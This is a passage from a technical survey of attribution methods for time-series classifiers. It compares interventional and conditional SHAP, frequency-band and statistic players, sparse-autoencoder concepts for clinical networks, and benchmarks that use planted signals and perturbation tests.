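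| Visible electrodes | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When only the second electrode is visible, conditional replacement fills in a spike at the first, so the score rises to 1. Averaging over both orders of revealing the electrodes gives each a Shapley value of 0.25. Interventional replacement gives 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. The conditional result doesn't violate the null-player axiom. Although the classifier never reads the second electrode, revealing it first raises the score in the conditional game because it carries information about the first electrode.

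The interventional values come partly from impossible recordings. When the first electrode is visible and the second is hidden, half of the filled-in recordings have a spike on the first only. That does no harm here, but it means that the map can depend on behaviour that no real recording would trigger. Three classifiers that return the same score for every possible recording illustrate this:

| What the classifier needs for a score of 1 | Interventional values | Conditional values |
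|---|---|---|
| a spike on the first electrode | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| a spike on the second electrode | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| spikes on both | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The three classifiers are interchangeable as long as the electrodes agree. If the second electrode comes loose and records nothing, only the first classifier still detects the patient's spikes. Only the interventional values indicate this risk, so a reader of the conditional map would have no reason to prefer one classifier to another.

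Unrealistic inputs also leave explanations open to deliberate manipulation, which Sarpong and Commey list among the common failures of attribution methods.

### The dispute over which to use

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages in 2017. Because these are hard to compute, they treated the features as independent, which turned the calculation into the interventional one. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that this shortcut can make explanations very wrong. In their view, v(S) should be the best guess at the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

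Janzing and colleagues argue that the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong. In their view, an explanation concerns a program and its inputs. Changing one input does not change the others, even if they are related in the outside world, so the hidden inputs should keep their usual distribution. The only causal claim this requires is that the inputs determine the output, so cause and effect in the patient are not relevant.

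Both papers use simulations to support their case, but each measures error against its own definition of the true value. Aas and colleagues used the conditional Shapley values. With three features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent but was less accurate than the conditional methods when the correlation was high. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, but their true value was the interventional one, which is each coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean. Interventional replacement was more accurate by that measure. The simulations show how well each method computes its target, but not which target is right.

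Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Their first case is a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a model on data from a lending website, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was expected, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change in the score when a feature moves to its average. Still, the experiment illustrates that changing a feature the bank's model ignores will not help an applicant get a loan.

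The second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had ignored. This is useful to a biologist who wants candidates for further experiments, even though the model never used some of those genes.

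Interventional replacement is better suited to explaining what a classifier does, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most explanations of models. Its weakness is that it creates unrealistic series, which an analyst can limit by choosing players and backgrounds carefully. For instance, a filled-in series has fewer abrupt joins when the players are long segments rather than single time points.

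Conditional replacement is difficult in practice with time series because an analyst has to estimate how the hidden part is distributed for every coalition. Aas and colleagues offer several methods, such as assuming a bell curve or giving more weight to training examples that resemble the visible part. The weighting method worked well only when few features were visible, so in their ten-feature tests they switched to a bell curve or a related model once more than three were visible. A series with hundreds of time points would need a much more elaborate model of the data, and errors in that model would cause errors in the map.

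Conditional replacement also works poorly for occlusion when the window is short. In a smooth signal, the measurements on either side of a five-point gap nearly determine the missing values. The replacement is then almost the same as the original, so the score barely changes, and the whole map can be close to zero even though the classifier depends on the signal.

Conditional replacement can nevertheless show that a model's output varies with a feature the model doesn't use, which interventional replacement cannot. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from four features of 25,535 people, including age and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it is correlated with features the model does use. Similarly, if a bank withholds age from its fraud network but keeps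 it on file, conditional values could show that the scores still vary with age, although simply comparing scores across age groups would also detect this.

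## Classifiers that rely on frequency or shape

Even with a well-chosen background, a map over time points shows where the evidence is but not which property of the signal mattered. Suppose every series in a dataset is a sine wave 200 time points long. The wave completes ten cycles in the slow class and fourteen in the fast class. A frequency classifier measures A, the strength of the ten-cycle wave in the series, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score for "slow" is 0.1 + 0.8A, so a slow series scores 0.9 and a fast one scores 0.1.

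If the segments are the ten cycles of a slow series and zeros replace the hidden ones, each cycle supplies a tenth of A. Hiding any one cycle lowers the score by 0.08, and each cycle's Shapley value is also 0.08, so both maps are flat. If the classifier instead returned 0.9 whenever A exceeded 0.5, and 0.1 otherwise, the Shapley values would stay the same but the occlusion map would be blank, because the other nine cycles would keep A above 0.5.

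A strength classifier measures the energy of a wave regardless of its frequency. It returns 0.9 for any full-strength wave and proportionally less when some cycles are missing, down to 0.1 for a flat line. On the slow series, its map is the same as the frequency classifier's, with 0.08 for every cycle. The map does not show that the strength classifier also returns 0.9 for every fast series and therefore cannot distinguish the classes.

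Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, analyse a network that infers heart rate from a PPG, an optical recording of blood volume. The most important frequency was related to the heartbeat in one recording but was an artefact in another. A map over time points could hardly distinguish the two cases, because a frequency component runs through the whole recording.

### Slices, frequency bands and statistics as players

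SHAP can use players other than stretches of time. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) defines three kinds of player for time series and estimates their SHAP values with KernelSHAP. The first is a slice of time, whose values are replaced with an average, random noise or values from another series.

The second kind is a band of frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of sine waves and gives the size and position of each. Let X be the transform of the series to be explained and R the transform of a series drawn from the data. To hide a band, timeXplain swaps its waves for those of the other series:

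$$Z_\omega=\begin{cases}X_\omega & \text{if }\omega=0\text{ or the band containing }\omega\text{ is visible,}\\ R_\omega & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The inverse transform then turns Z back into an ordinary series, which any classifier can score. The ω = 0 term, which is the average level of the series, always stays. Alternatively, a filter can remove the band without replacing it. Filters can leave their own artefacts, and Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend a type that cuts less sharply but behaves more predictably.

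Frequency bands can be limited to slices of the recording. Three slices of time and three bands give nine players, one for each band in each slice. For each slice, the method copies the entire series and alters that slice's hidden bands. It then takes each slice from its own copy and joins the slices, fading each into the next to avoid jumps. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, which usually hold more of the information.

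The third kind of player is a summary statistic, either the mean or the variance. With only two players, exact Shapley values require just four coalitions. Hiding the mean shifts the whole series to a background mean, and hiding the variance stretches or shrinks the series around its mean to match a background variance. Suppose a patient's heart rate has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, while the background has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. A reading of 100 becomes 80 with the mean hidden, 95 with the variance hidden and 75 with both hidden. If the analyst has rescaled every series to the same mean and variance, both players get a Shapley value of zero.

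Frequency bands help with the sine waves, but only if a removed band is replaced with something suitable. The table below uses two bands, one around ten cycles and one around fourteen.

| Players and replacement | Frequency classifier | Strength classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cycles, zeros | 0.08 each | 0.08 each |
| Two bands, zeros | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Two bands, a fast series | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 and −0.4 |

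With zeros as the background, hiding the ten-cycle band removes the only wave in the series, so both classifiers lose their whole score and their maps are identical again. With a fast series as the background, the strength classifier's values cancel out, because it scores both waves the same. A map over time slices with that background would also differ between the classifiers, since its values would add up to 0 for the strength classifier and 0.8 for the other, but only the map over frequency bands identifies the ten-cycle wave as the evidence.

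*Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) connects two difficulties: a dominant frequency is hard to show in the time domain, and a time series has no clear equivalent of the black pixels that are often taken to represent the absence of a feature in an image.

Later methods hide frequencies without computing Shapley values. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) masks parts of the spectrum, or of a time-frequency grid, and reports better results than strong existing methods on several tasks. *FLEXtime* (2024) learns how much of each frequency band to keep. It did better than a version that learned a mask over single frequencies, although the researchers had built that version themselves. Masking single frequencies may have the same drawback as masking single time points, since neighbours share the evidence.

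### Two classifiers of one hand movement

In the GunPoint recordings, an actor either draws and aims a gun or only points a finger. Mujkanovic and colleagues explained how two classifiers, the shapelet transform and WEASEL, recognised one of the pointing movements. The shapelet transform looks for short, characteristic shapes anywhere in the series, and WEASEL converts the frequency content of short windows into "words" and counts them.

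The shapelet classifier relied mostly on a dip just after the actor lowered the arm, which agrees with earlier research on this dataset. WEASEL relied on low frequencies as the hand moved up and during the dip, and on high frequencies as the arm came down. Mujkanovic and colleagues presume that the high frequencies reflect a small bump in the curve.

Two classifiers can evidently reach the same correct answer from different evidence, but the example exaggerates how clearly the maps show it. The researchers used time slices for the shapelet classifier and frequency bands for WEASEL, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of players. Explaining both classifiers with the same grid of slices and bands would have been fairer. The example also covers only one recording.

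Mujkanovic and colleagues chose the players, the parts of the input to hide, from what they knew about each classifier. A poor choice can mislead. Suppose a classifier uses only the spectrum, and the analyst hides a time slice that contains a spike. Removing the spike weakens some frequencies and changes the score, so the slice gets a high value even though the classifier doesn't use the spike's position in time. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that the user may need to know something about the model before choosing what to hide. This is a drawback for a method meant to work on any model, and the user may not have that knowledge about a neural network.

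They tested only the time slices, on 61 datasets, and left the frequency bands for later work. For most of the seven classifiers, the maps were most faithful when hidden values were replaced with the overall mean or noise. Replacing them with the average at each time point gave the worst results, because that average keeps much of the structure that hiding should remove.

### When the labels depend on hidden properties

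In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) tested how ordinary attribution methods behave when the class depends on what they call latent properties, which describe how the whole series is generated, rather than on a particular stretch of it. Their artificial series consisted of either one sine wave or the sum of ten, with added noise.

In four experiments, the class depended on whether the series contained a certain shape that was a fifth as long as the series. The shape was at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or in a random position. In the other six, the classes differed in the frequency, the phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or the amplitude of the dominant wave, with two experiments for each. The researchers trained three recurrent and three convolutional networks and explained them with KernelSHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.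 One recurrent network had a built-in attention mechanism, whose weights served as a fifth explanation.

The methods failed to produce interpretable maps when the class depended on a latent property. Poor classifier accuracy does not explain this failure in general. The networks' average accuracies ranged from 91 to 97 per cent in the frequency experiments, compared with 62 to 93 per cent in the shape experiments. The exceptions are two of the recurrent networks tested on phase, which were right only 52 and 54 per cent of the time and so had learned almost nothing to explain. The researchers also ran the methods on vibration recordings from ball bearings, a real maintenance problem with known latent patterns. The three networks they report for this problem were at least 98 per cent accurate.

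A map can be faithful to the classifier and still be uninterpretable. The flat map of the frequency classifier above contains the exact Shapley values, but a row of numbers over time cannot show a frequency. KernelSHAP would need different players to do that, and Schröder and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the attention mechanism could be adapted to score latent properties directly. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, states that to their knowledge no existing method could score them. They seem to have overlooked timeXplain's frequency bands, introduced about three years earlier.

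*What about the Latent Space?* recommends first looking at several maps. A map that highlights one segment probably indicates a distinctive shape, while an unreadable map suggests a latent property. These are reasonable first guesses, but either can be wrong. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe how a spike can stand out in the map of a classifier that uses only the spectrum. A classifier that recognises the shape of a heartbeat can also have a flat map, because the shape recurs every second.

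If the maps are unreadable, the paper recommends counterfactual explanations, which find a similar series from the other class so that the user can compare the two curves. In the phase and amplitude experiments, the pairs correctly showed a shifted or higher peak. Another option is to compute the suspected property first and train a new classifier on it. The attribution then refers to a named property, as with the features of a tree ensemble, but it explains the new classifier and not the original one.

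The 2022 study *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection* also used artificial sine waves to test explanations of periodic signals. It required the maps to highlight what distinguishes a class, leave out what does not, and differ from sample to sample. Each method it tested only partly succeeded.

### Units of explanation inside the model

The analyst still has to choose the frequency bands and statistics. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead look for units in a network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time.

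The data are the first 48 hours of intensive-care stays, with up to 135 measurements and treatments. For each variable v observed in hour t, the clinical network computes a list of 64 to 128 numbers, $h_{t,v}$. The autoencoder approximates this list as

$$\hat h_{t,v}=b+\sum_{k=1}^{1280}a_k(t)\,w_{k,v}\,p_k .$$

Each of the 1,280 dictionary entries, or concepts, has a fixed list of numbers $p_k$ and weights $w_{k,v}$ for at most three variables. The activation $a_k(t)$ measures how strongly the concept is present in hour $t$. For each patient, the method places up to four bell-shaped time windows per concept, keeps the 128 strongest windows overall and suppresses activity outside them, without changing the clinical network.

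A concept can be present without affecting the prediction, so the researchers train a separate selector. It weights the windows so that about 64 of them reproduce the network's prediction, while the remaining windows give a different one. A language model then names each concept from the records of patients in whom it was especially active. One concept combines low carbon dioxide in the blood with a strongly negative base excess, both signs of acidosis. Its third variable is a type of insulin, which may be there only because diabetic patients often had acidosis. Patients with this concept active had 5.5 times higher odds of death than the others.

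Yeo and colleagues compared the concepts with attribution methods on five networks and three tasks, including predicting death in hospital. They altered the 10 to 50 per cent of observations that each method ranked highest and averaged the change in the prediction. In their main test, they replaced each of these observations with the same patient's value for that variable at the nearest time. In two other tests, they deleted the observations or replaced them with the median in the training data. Each cell below gives the result for the concepts, then the best result among the other methods. Higher values are better.

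| Network | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.197 / 0.191 | 0.092 / 0.100 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.071 / 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.118 / 0.143 | 0.099 / 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.074 / 0.100 | 0.038 / 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.067 / 0.252 | 0.015 / 0.106 |

The concepts performed best on four of the five networks in the main test, but on only two in the deletion test and one in the median test. The median test may favour Integrated Gradients and a related method, since both used the median as their reference value. The concepts failed on STraTS in all three tests. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the way the network averages its internal activity, which mixes the variables, so the dictionary cannot link a pattern to the variable it belongs to.

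TimeSHAP scored only 0.009 to 0.029 in the main test, perhaps because it assigns separate values to only a few cells and so cannot usefully rank the rest of the 10 to 50 per cent. The concepts also had an advantage, because the selector's training rewards choosing windows whose removal changes the prediction. But that training is not enough by itself, since the result fell to 0.038 when the researchers applied the same objective to the raw internal activity without the dictionary.

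It is less clear whether the concepts describe the network or the patients. When the autoencoder and selector were retrained on the same network, 77 per cent of matched concepts shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. The figure was similar between different networks, at 78 to 88 per cent, so the groups of variables seem to come largely from the data. The networks differed much more in which patients activated a concept and how much it mattered to the prediction.

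Much of the concepts' advantage also comes from their names. A language model and a panel of four clinicians both preferred written explanations based on the concepts to ones based on Integrated Gradients, both for reasoning in clinical concepts and for usefulness in practice. The two kinds of explanation were nearly equal on faithfulness. Without the names, the concepts no longer clearly outperformed attributions to single observations.

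A concept's definition also does not specify a shape or a level. Another concept in the dictionary has the same two main variables as the acidosis concept, blood carbon dioxide and base excess, but it marks patients in whom both are normal. The odds of death when it is active are 0.14 times the odds when it is not. The variables and time windows do not distinguish the two concepts, so a clinician has to look at the measurements to tell them apart.

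## Testing attribution maps on data with a known answer

An attribution map for a real recording can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows beforehand which time points the classifier relies on. Researchers therefore use artificial data. They generate noise, add a signal that differs between the classes, and record where the signal is. If a classifier trained on these series is accurate, it presumably uses the signal, because the researchers added no other difference between the classes. A good map should then highlight the signal's location.

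In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) write each series as x = n + f, where n is background noise and f is a signal that is zero outside a window of 30 or 60 of the 150 time points. The window's position varies randomly between series, so a network cannot learn to check a fixed position.

### Precision and recall for time points

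A map gives every time point a number, and a threshold turns these numbers into a set of highlighted points. Precision is the share of highlighted points that belong to the planted signal. Recall is the share of the planted signal that the map highlights. Suppose a series has ten time points and the signal covers points 4 to 7.

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
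| Map value | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Lowering the threshold highlights more points:

| Highlighted | Planted points among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| top 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| top 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| all 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Most studies plot precision against recall at every threshold and report the area under the curve, A. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about p, the share of the series that the planted signal occupies, which is 0.4 here. Because longer signals are easier to hit by chance, Baer and colleagues convert A to (A − p)/(1 − p). A random map then scores about 0, whatever the length of the signal.

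### The 2020 benchmark

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to compare explanation methods systematically across several kinds of network for multichannel series. Its 70 datasets combine ten layouts of planted values with seven kinds of background noise. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most layouts, the planted values are raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other. They occupy a block in the middle, a block whose position varies between series, a few channels over most of the recording, or most channels for a short time. In the other layouts, only the position of the block distinguishes the classes.

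The researchers trained two recurrent networks, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, and reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 per cent. The explanation methods included DeepSHAP, Shapley value sampling, occlusion, and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at noisy points between a background and the actual series.

This benchmark weights precision and recall by attribution instead of counting points. If we highlight the top four points in the map above, they hold 1.45 units of attribution, 0.90 of it on the signal, so weighted precision is 0.62. The whole signal holds 1.20 units, so weighted recall is 0.75, even though only half of the signal's points are highlighted. Planted values with zero attribution don't lower recall, so a map that highlights one planted value out of hundreds has perfect recall if the rest have zero attribution.

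Even so, many combinations of network and method produced maps about as good as random ones, and the choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Ismail and colleagues also replaced the highest-ranked values with fresh noise to see which ones the network relied on. The methods for which accuracy fell fastest mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

### The right moment, but every channel

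The maps usually highlighted the right time steps, but at those steps they highlighted almost every channel, whether or not it carried any signal. Recall for channels was therefore very high and precision very low.

The problem seems to come from combining the time and channel dimensions. Ismail and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, into time series. The maps were readable when all 784 pixels formed one channel, but already harder to read with two channels of 392 steps. An ordinary image network given the whole table as a picture also produced clearer maps than the temporal network. The researchers leave the mathematical cause open. For occlusion, the set-up may be part of the cause, because it hid regions of neighbouring values within a time step and so could not always separate one channel from the next.

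Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps first and then channels. It sets all channels at one time step to zero, recomputes the map and adds up the changes across the whole map to get the step's time score. If that score exceeds a threshold, the method hides one channel at a time and computes a channel score in the same way. Each channel's final value at that step is the time score multiplied by the channel score. Suppose a step has a time score of 5, and the original map gave two of its channels the same value. If hiding one channel changes the map by 3 and hiding the other changes it by 0.2, their new values are 15 and 1.

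The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for the temporal convolutional network.

| Map | Block in the middle | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling helped, but the scores are still low. In the full-size version of these layouts, the block fills more than 35 per cent of the table, so a random map would score about 0.35. Rescaling did not improve Gradient SHAP, probably because that method adds random noise and its maps change from run to run even when nothing is hidden.

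The method also takes much more computation. If a tenth of the 50 steps pass the threshold, it needs about 300 new maps. A faster variant scores each step and each channel only once, which takes 100 maps. But if one channel matters only at step 10 and another only at step 40, this variant gives high values to both channels at both steps.

### Newer benchmarks

For years, each research group wrote its own code for planting signals. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that generates the series, stores the location of each signal and scores the maps. Besides the precision–recall curve, the package includes some simpler measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all attribution that falls on the signal, which is 1.2 out of 2, or 0.6, for the ten-point map above. A map passes the pointing game if its highest point lies on the signal, as it does in that map. The paper does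 not test SHAP or occlusion with the package.

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports new SHAP results on four datasets with planted signals. The scores are again areas under the precision–recall curve.

| Method | FreqSum | SeqComb, one channel | SeqComb, several channels | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
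| Gradient SHAP | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

KernelSHAP did hardly better than chance. The method or its settings caused this, rather than the network, because DeepSHAP found much more of the signal when explaining the same kind of convolutional network. DeepLIFT, which uses a single reference, scored within 0.01 of DeepSHAP on all four datasets, so DeepSHAP's additional backgrounds made little difference here.

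TimeSliver's lead is harder to interpret. It is a classifier with a built-in explanation, so its maps describe a different network from the one the SHAP methods explained. It may lead simply because it relies on more of the planted signal.

Baer and colleagues report the most detailed recent results for occlusion. Their main aim was to compare such scores with perturbation tests. They planted four shapes, which differed between the classes in height or length, and trained two convolutional networks. The table averages their published scores over both classes and both kinds of difference, on the scale where 0 is chance.

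| Planted shape | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Pulse | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Rising trend | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Level shift | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Both networks classified at least 98 per cent of the level-shift series correctly, yet the occlusion maps for these series were no better than random.

### What the network actually uses

The maps of the level shifts may be wrong, or they may correctly describe networks that don't use the whole shift. Baer and colleagues suggest that attributions for these series concentrate on the points where the level changes. The edges of a shift are enough to measure its length, so a map that marked only the edges could describe the network perfectly and still have low recall.

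Ismail and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their benchmark, and a simple calculation shows how large it can be. The full-size block in the middle contains at least 875 values, each with a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a classifier that averages three of these values and checks the sign is right 95.8 per cent of the time, which meets the benchmark's accuracy requirement. Averaging nine values raises this to 99.9 per cent. A faithful map of the three-value classifier would highlight about 0.3 per cent of the planted points. A real network probably uses many more, but the number cannot be determined from its accuracy.

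Planting a signal in one part of a series can also create evidence elsewhere in it. Baer warns that a network may exploit unintended differences between the classes, such as differences in overall signal statistics. Standardisation, which Baer and colleagues apply to their series before training, can cause such differences. If each series is rescaled separately to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a level shift of height 2 over 30 of the 150 points lowers the average of the remaining points to about −0.31, and a shift over 60 points lowers it to about −0.57. A network could then identify the class from the background alone. With InceptionTime, the occlusion maps for the longer shift scored −0.18, which means that they gave more weight to points outside the shift.

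When the classes differ in signal length, the window does not contain all the evidence, even without rescaling. To recognise a short signal, a network must also detect that the signal is absent from the neighbouring points.

*AttributionLab* (2023) states the general objection that a designer can link a feature to the class but can't guarantee that a network will use it. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, add that if a network relies on background noise, a faithful explanation will highlight that noise. A benchmark with planted signals would mark that explanation wrong.

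A low score is therefore ambiguous. A high score is better evidence, because a method with access only to the network is unlikely to find the planted signal repeatedly if the network does not use it.

### Measuring the answer from the model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use the classifier to determine the correct attributions. They start with drawings of artificial birds and turn each outline into a series by measuring the distance from the bird's centre to successive points on its edge. The longest series has 1,251 time points. To find out how much a wing matters, they remove it from the drawing, trace the new outline and record how far the classifier's score falls. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the classifier has been trained on series like the altered ones.

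They explained a MultiRocket classifier and measured how far each map overlapped with the true distribution of importance, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 |
| LIME | 0.442 |
| TSHAP | 0.424 |
| TSHAP-ROI | 0.386 |
| KernelSHAP, one player per time point | 0.007 |

RISE, the best of the methods tested, hides random parts of the series and averages the results. KernelSHAP failed almost completely. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that one cause was treating time points as independent. Their use of a single average series as the background may be another.

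The benchmark no longer assumes that the classifier uses a planted signal, but its answer key consists of occlusion values. The key therefore assigns zero to redundant features, and a map of exact Shapley values would score lower for assigning them importance. This favors occlusion on a question where the two methods legitimately differ. The classifier was also weak, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall over the classes) of only 0.63. This does not invalidate the key, which describes what the classifier does whether or not its predictions are correct, but the results may not carry over to more accurate classifiers.

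### A classifier whose rule is known

Le Nguyen and Ifrim argue that attributions assigned by people are not the true attributions of a trained model. In their TSHAP paper, they avoid this problem by explaining the hand-written program from their test of backgrounds. The program returns "positive" if the frequencies of two bursts add up to more than 60, so it is known to use the bursts.

A highlighted point was scored as correct only if it lay in a burst and had the right sign. All the methods that needed a background used the 30 training series as that background.

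| Method | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP-ROI | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.780 |
| Occlusion, ten segments | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.950 |
| Shapley value sampling, ten segments | 0.801 | 0.614 | 0.946 |
| Dynamic WindowSHAP | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.694 |
| LIMESegment | 0.267 | 0.144 | 0.378 |
| Random map | 0.003 | 0.191 | 0.496 |

Occlusion and Shapley value sampling performed almost equally well, although occlusion took 0.4 seconds and sampling took 7.9. Both highlighted nearly all of the bursts but also much of the flat line, as expected when fixed segments extend past the end of a burst.

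Occlusion and Shapley value sampling differed more when the program returned the sum of the frequencies and the background was a flat line. Occlusion's similarity fell to 0.653, compared with 0.769 for Shapley value sampling. A sum has no interaction between the two bursts, so the difference probably arises within each burst, when a segment hides part of it and the program has to estimate the frequency from the rest.

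Even a known rule does not determine how to divide the credit. In the answer key for the classification, each burst's credit is its frequency minus 30. Suppose the background has two bursts of frequency 30, and the program returns 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative".

| Frequencies of the bursts | Answer key | Exact Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | 20 and −10 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
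| 40 and 35 | 10 and 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

In the top row, the answer key marks the burst of frequency 20 as evidence against the positive answer, but replacing it with a burst of frequency 30 never changes the program's output. In the bottom row, either burst alone is enough to exceed 60, so occlusion detects no effect. The key is a reasonable interpretation of the rule, but even exact Shapley values would not match it perfectly. Averaging over varied training series hides much of this mismatch, because some of those series contain bursts low enough to change the output.

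### Harder rules

The program is also much easier to explain than a trained network. Its series have one channel and are completely silent between the bursts, so a method never has to distinguish a signal from noise or one channel from another. The program has no layers or gradients, so it cannot be used to test DeepSHAP.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoLaX on artificial data in which identical shapes matter in some contexts and not in others. On one such dataset, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.36 for Integrated Gradients, 0.64 for SHAPEX and 0.93 for CoLaX. CoLaX scored 0.29 without the part that summarises the whole series. The comparison includes neither KernelSHAP nor occlusion. CoLaX learns its shapes from the true classes, which helps it find a planted shape even if the classifier doesn't depend on that shape.

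A hand-written program could remove that doubt. It might count a spike as abnormal only if the average heart rate in the rest of the series is low. The spike's location would then be only part of the correct answer, because the classification would also depend on every heartbeat in the average.

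## Testing attribution maps by altering the input

Real recordings don't come with labels showing which time points should matter, so researchers usually check a map against the classifier. They replace the time points that the map ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's score falls. If the classifier depends on those points, the score should fall quickly. This perturbation test needs no planted signal or expert, and it works on any classifier. But it alters the input much as SHAP and occlusion do, so it has the same problem with replacement values, and a method can do well on the test because it resembles the test.

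### Highest-ranked first, then lowest-ranked first

A fall in score is hard to interpret on its own, because some classifiers react strongly to any alteration. Even a random map would then seem to have found important points. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a measure that corrects for this, the degradation score. The test runs twice, once altering the highest-ranked points first and once starting with the lowest-ranked. Let $p^{\text{high}}_i$ and $p^{\text{low}}_i$ be the classifier's scores after i steps in the two orders. Over m steps, the degradation score is

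$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(p^{\text{low}}_i-p^{\text{high}}_i\bigr).$$

Suppose an intact series scores 0.9, and each step alters another tenth of its time points.

| Steps taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, highest-ranked first | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score, lowest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

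The differences add up to 2.4, so the degradation score is 2.4/5 = 0.48. The score can range from −1 to 1, and random maps average 0. A negative score means that the lowest-ranked points mattered more than the highest-ranked ones.

Many researchers still run only the test that removes the highest-ranked inputs first. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026), for example, calls a smoothed version of SHAP the most faithful of its methods because removing the body joints and moments that this version ranked highest lowered the network's confidence the most.

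*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) measured how much it helps to alter segments in both orders. It ranked several explanation methods for photographs under 40 combinations of network, segment size and replacement. Altering the highest-ranked segments first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and altering the lowest-ranked first produced 23. Ranking the methods by the difference between the two results produced only 7.

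A harsh replacement leaves little room for a good map to do better than random in the first order. If altering random segments already lowers the average score to 0.2, a perfect map can lower it by at most another 0.2. In the second order, the same map can keep the score up to 0.8 above the random result. A mild replacement leaves more room in the first order and less in the second, but the two amounts always add up to 1.

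Blücher and colleagues warn that if a test uses only one order, somebody could promote almost any method by picking a set-up in which it wins. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* does this on purpose and changes the outcome considerably through test settings that look harmless. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests on images often distinguish poorly between established methods and randomly generated maps.

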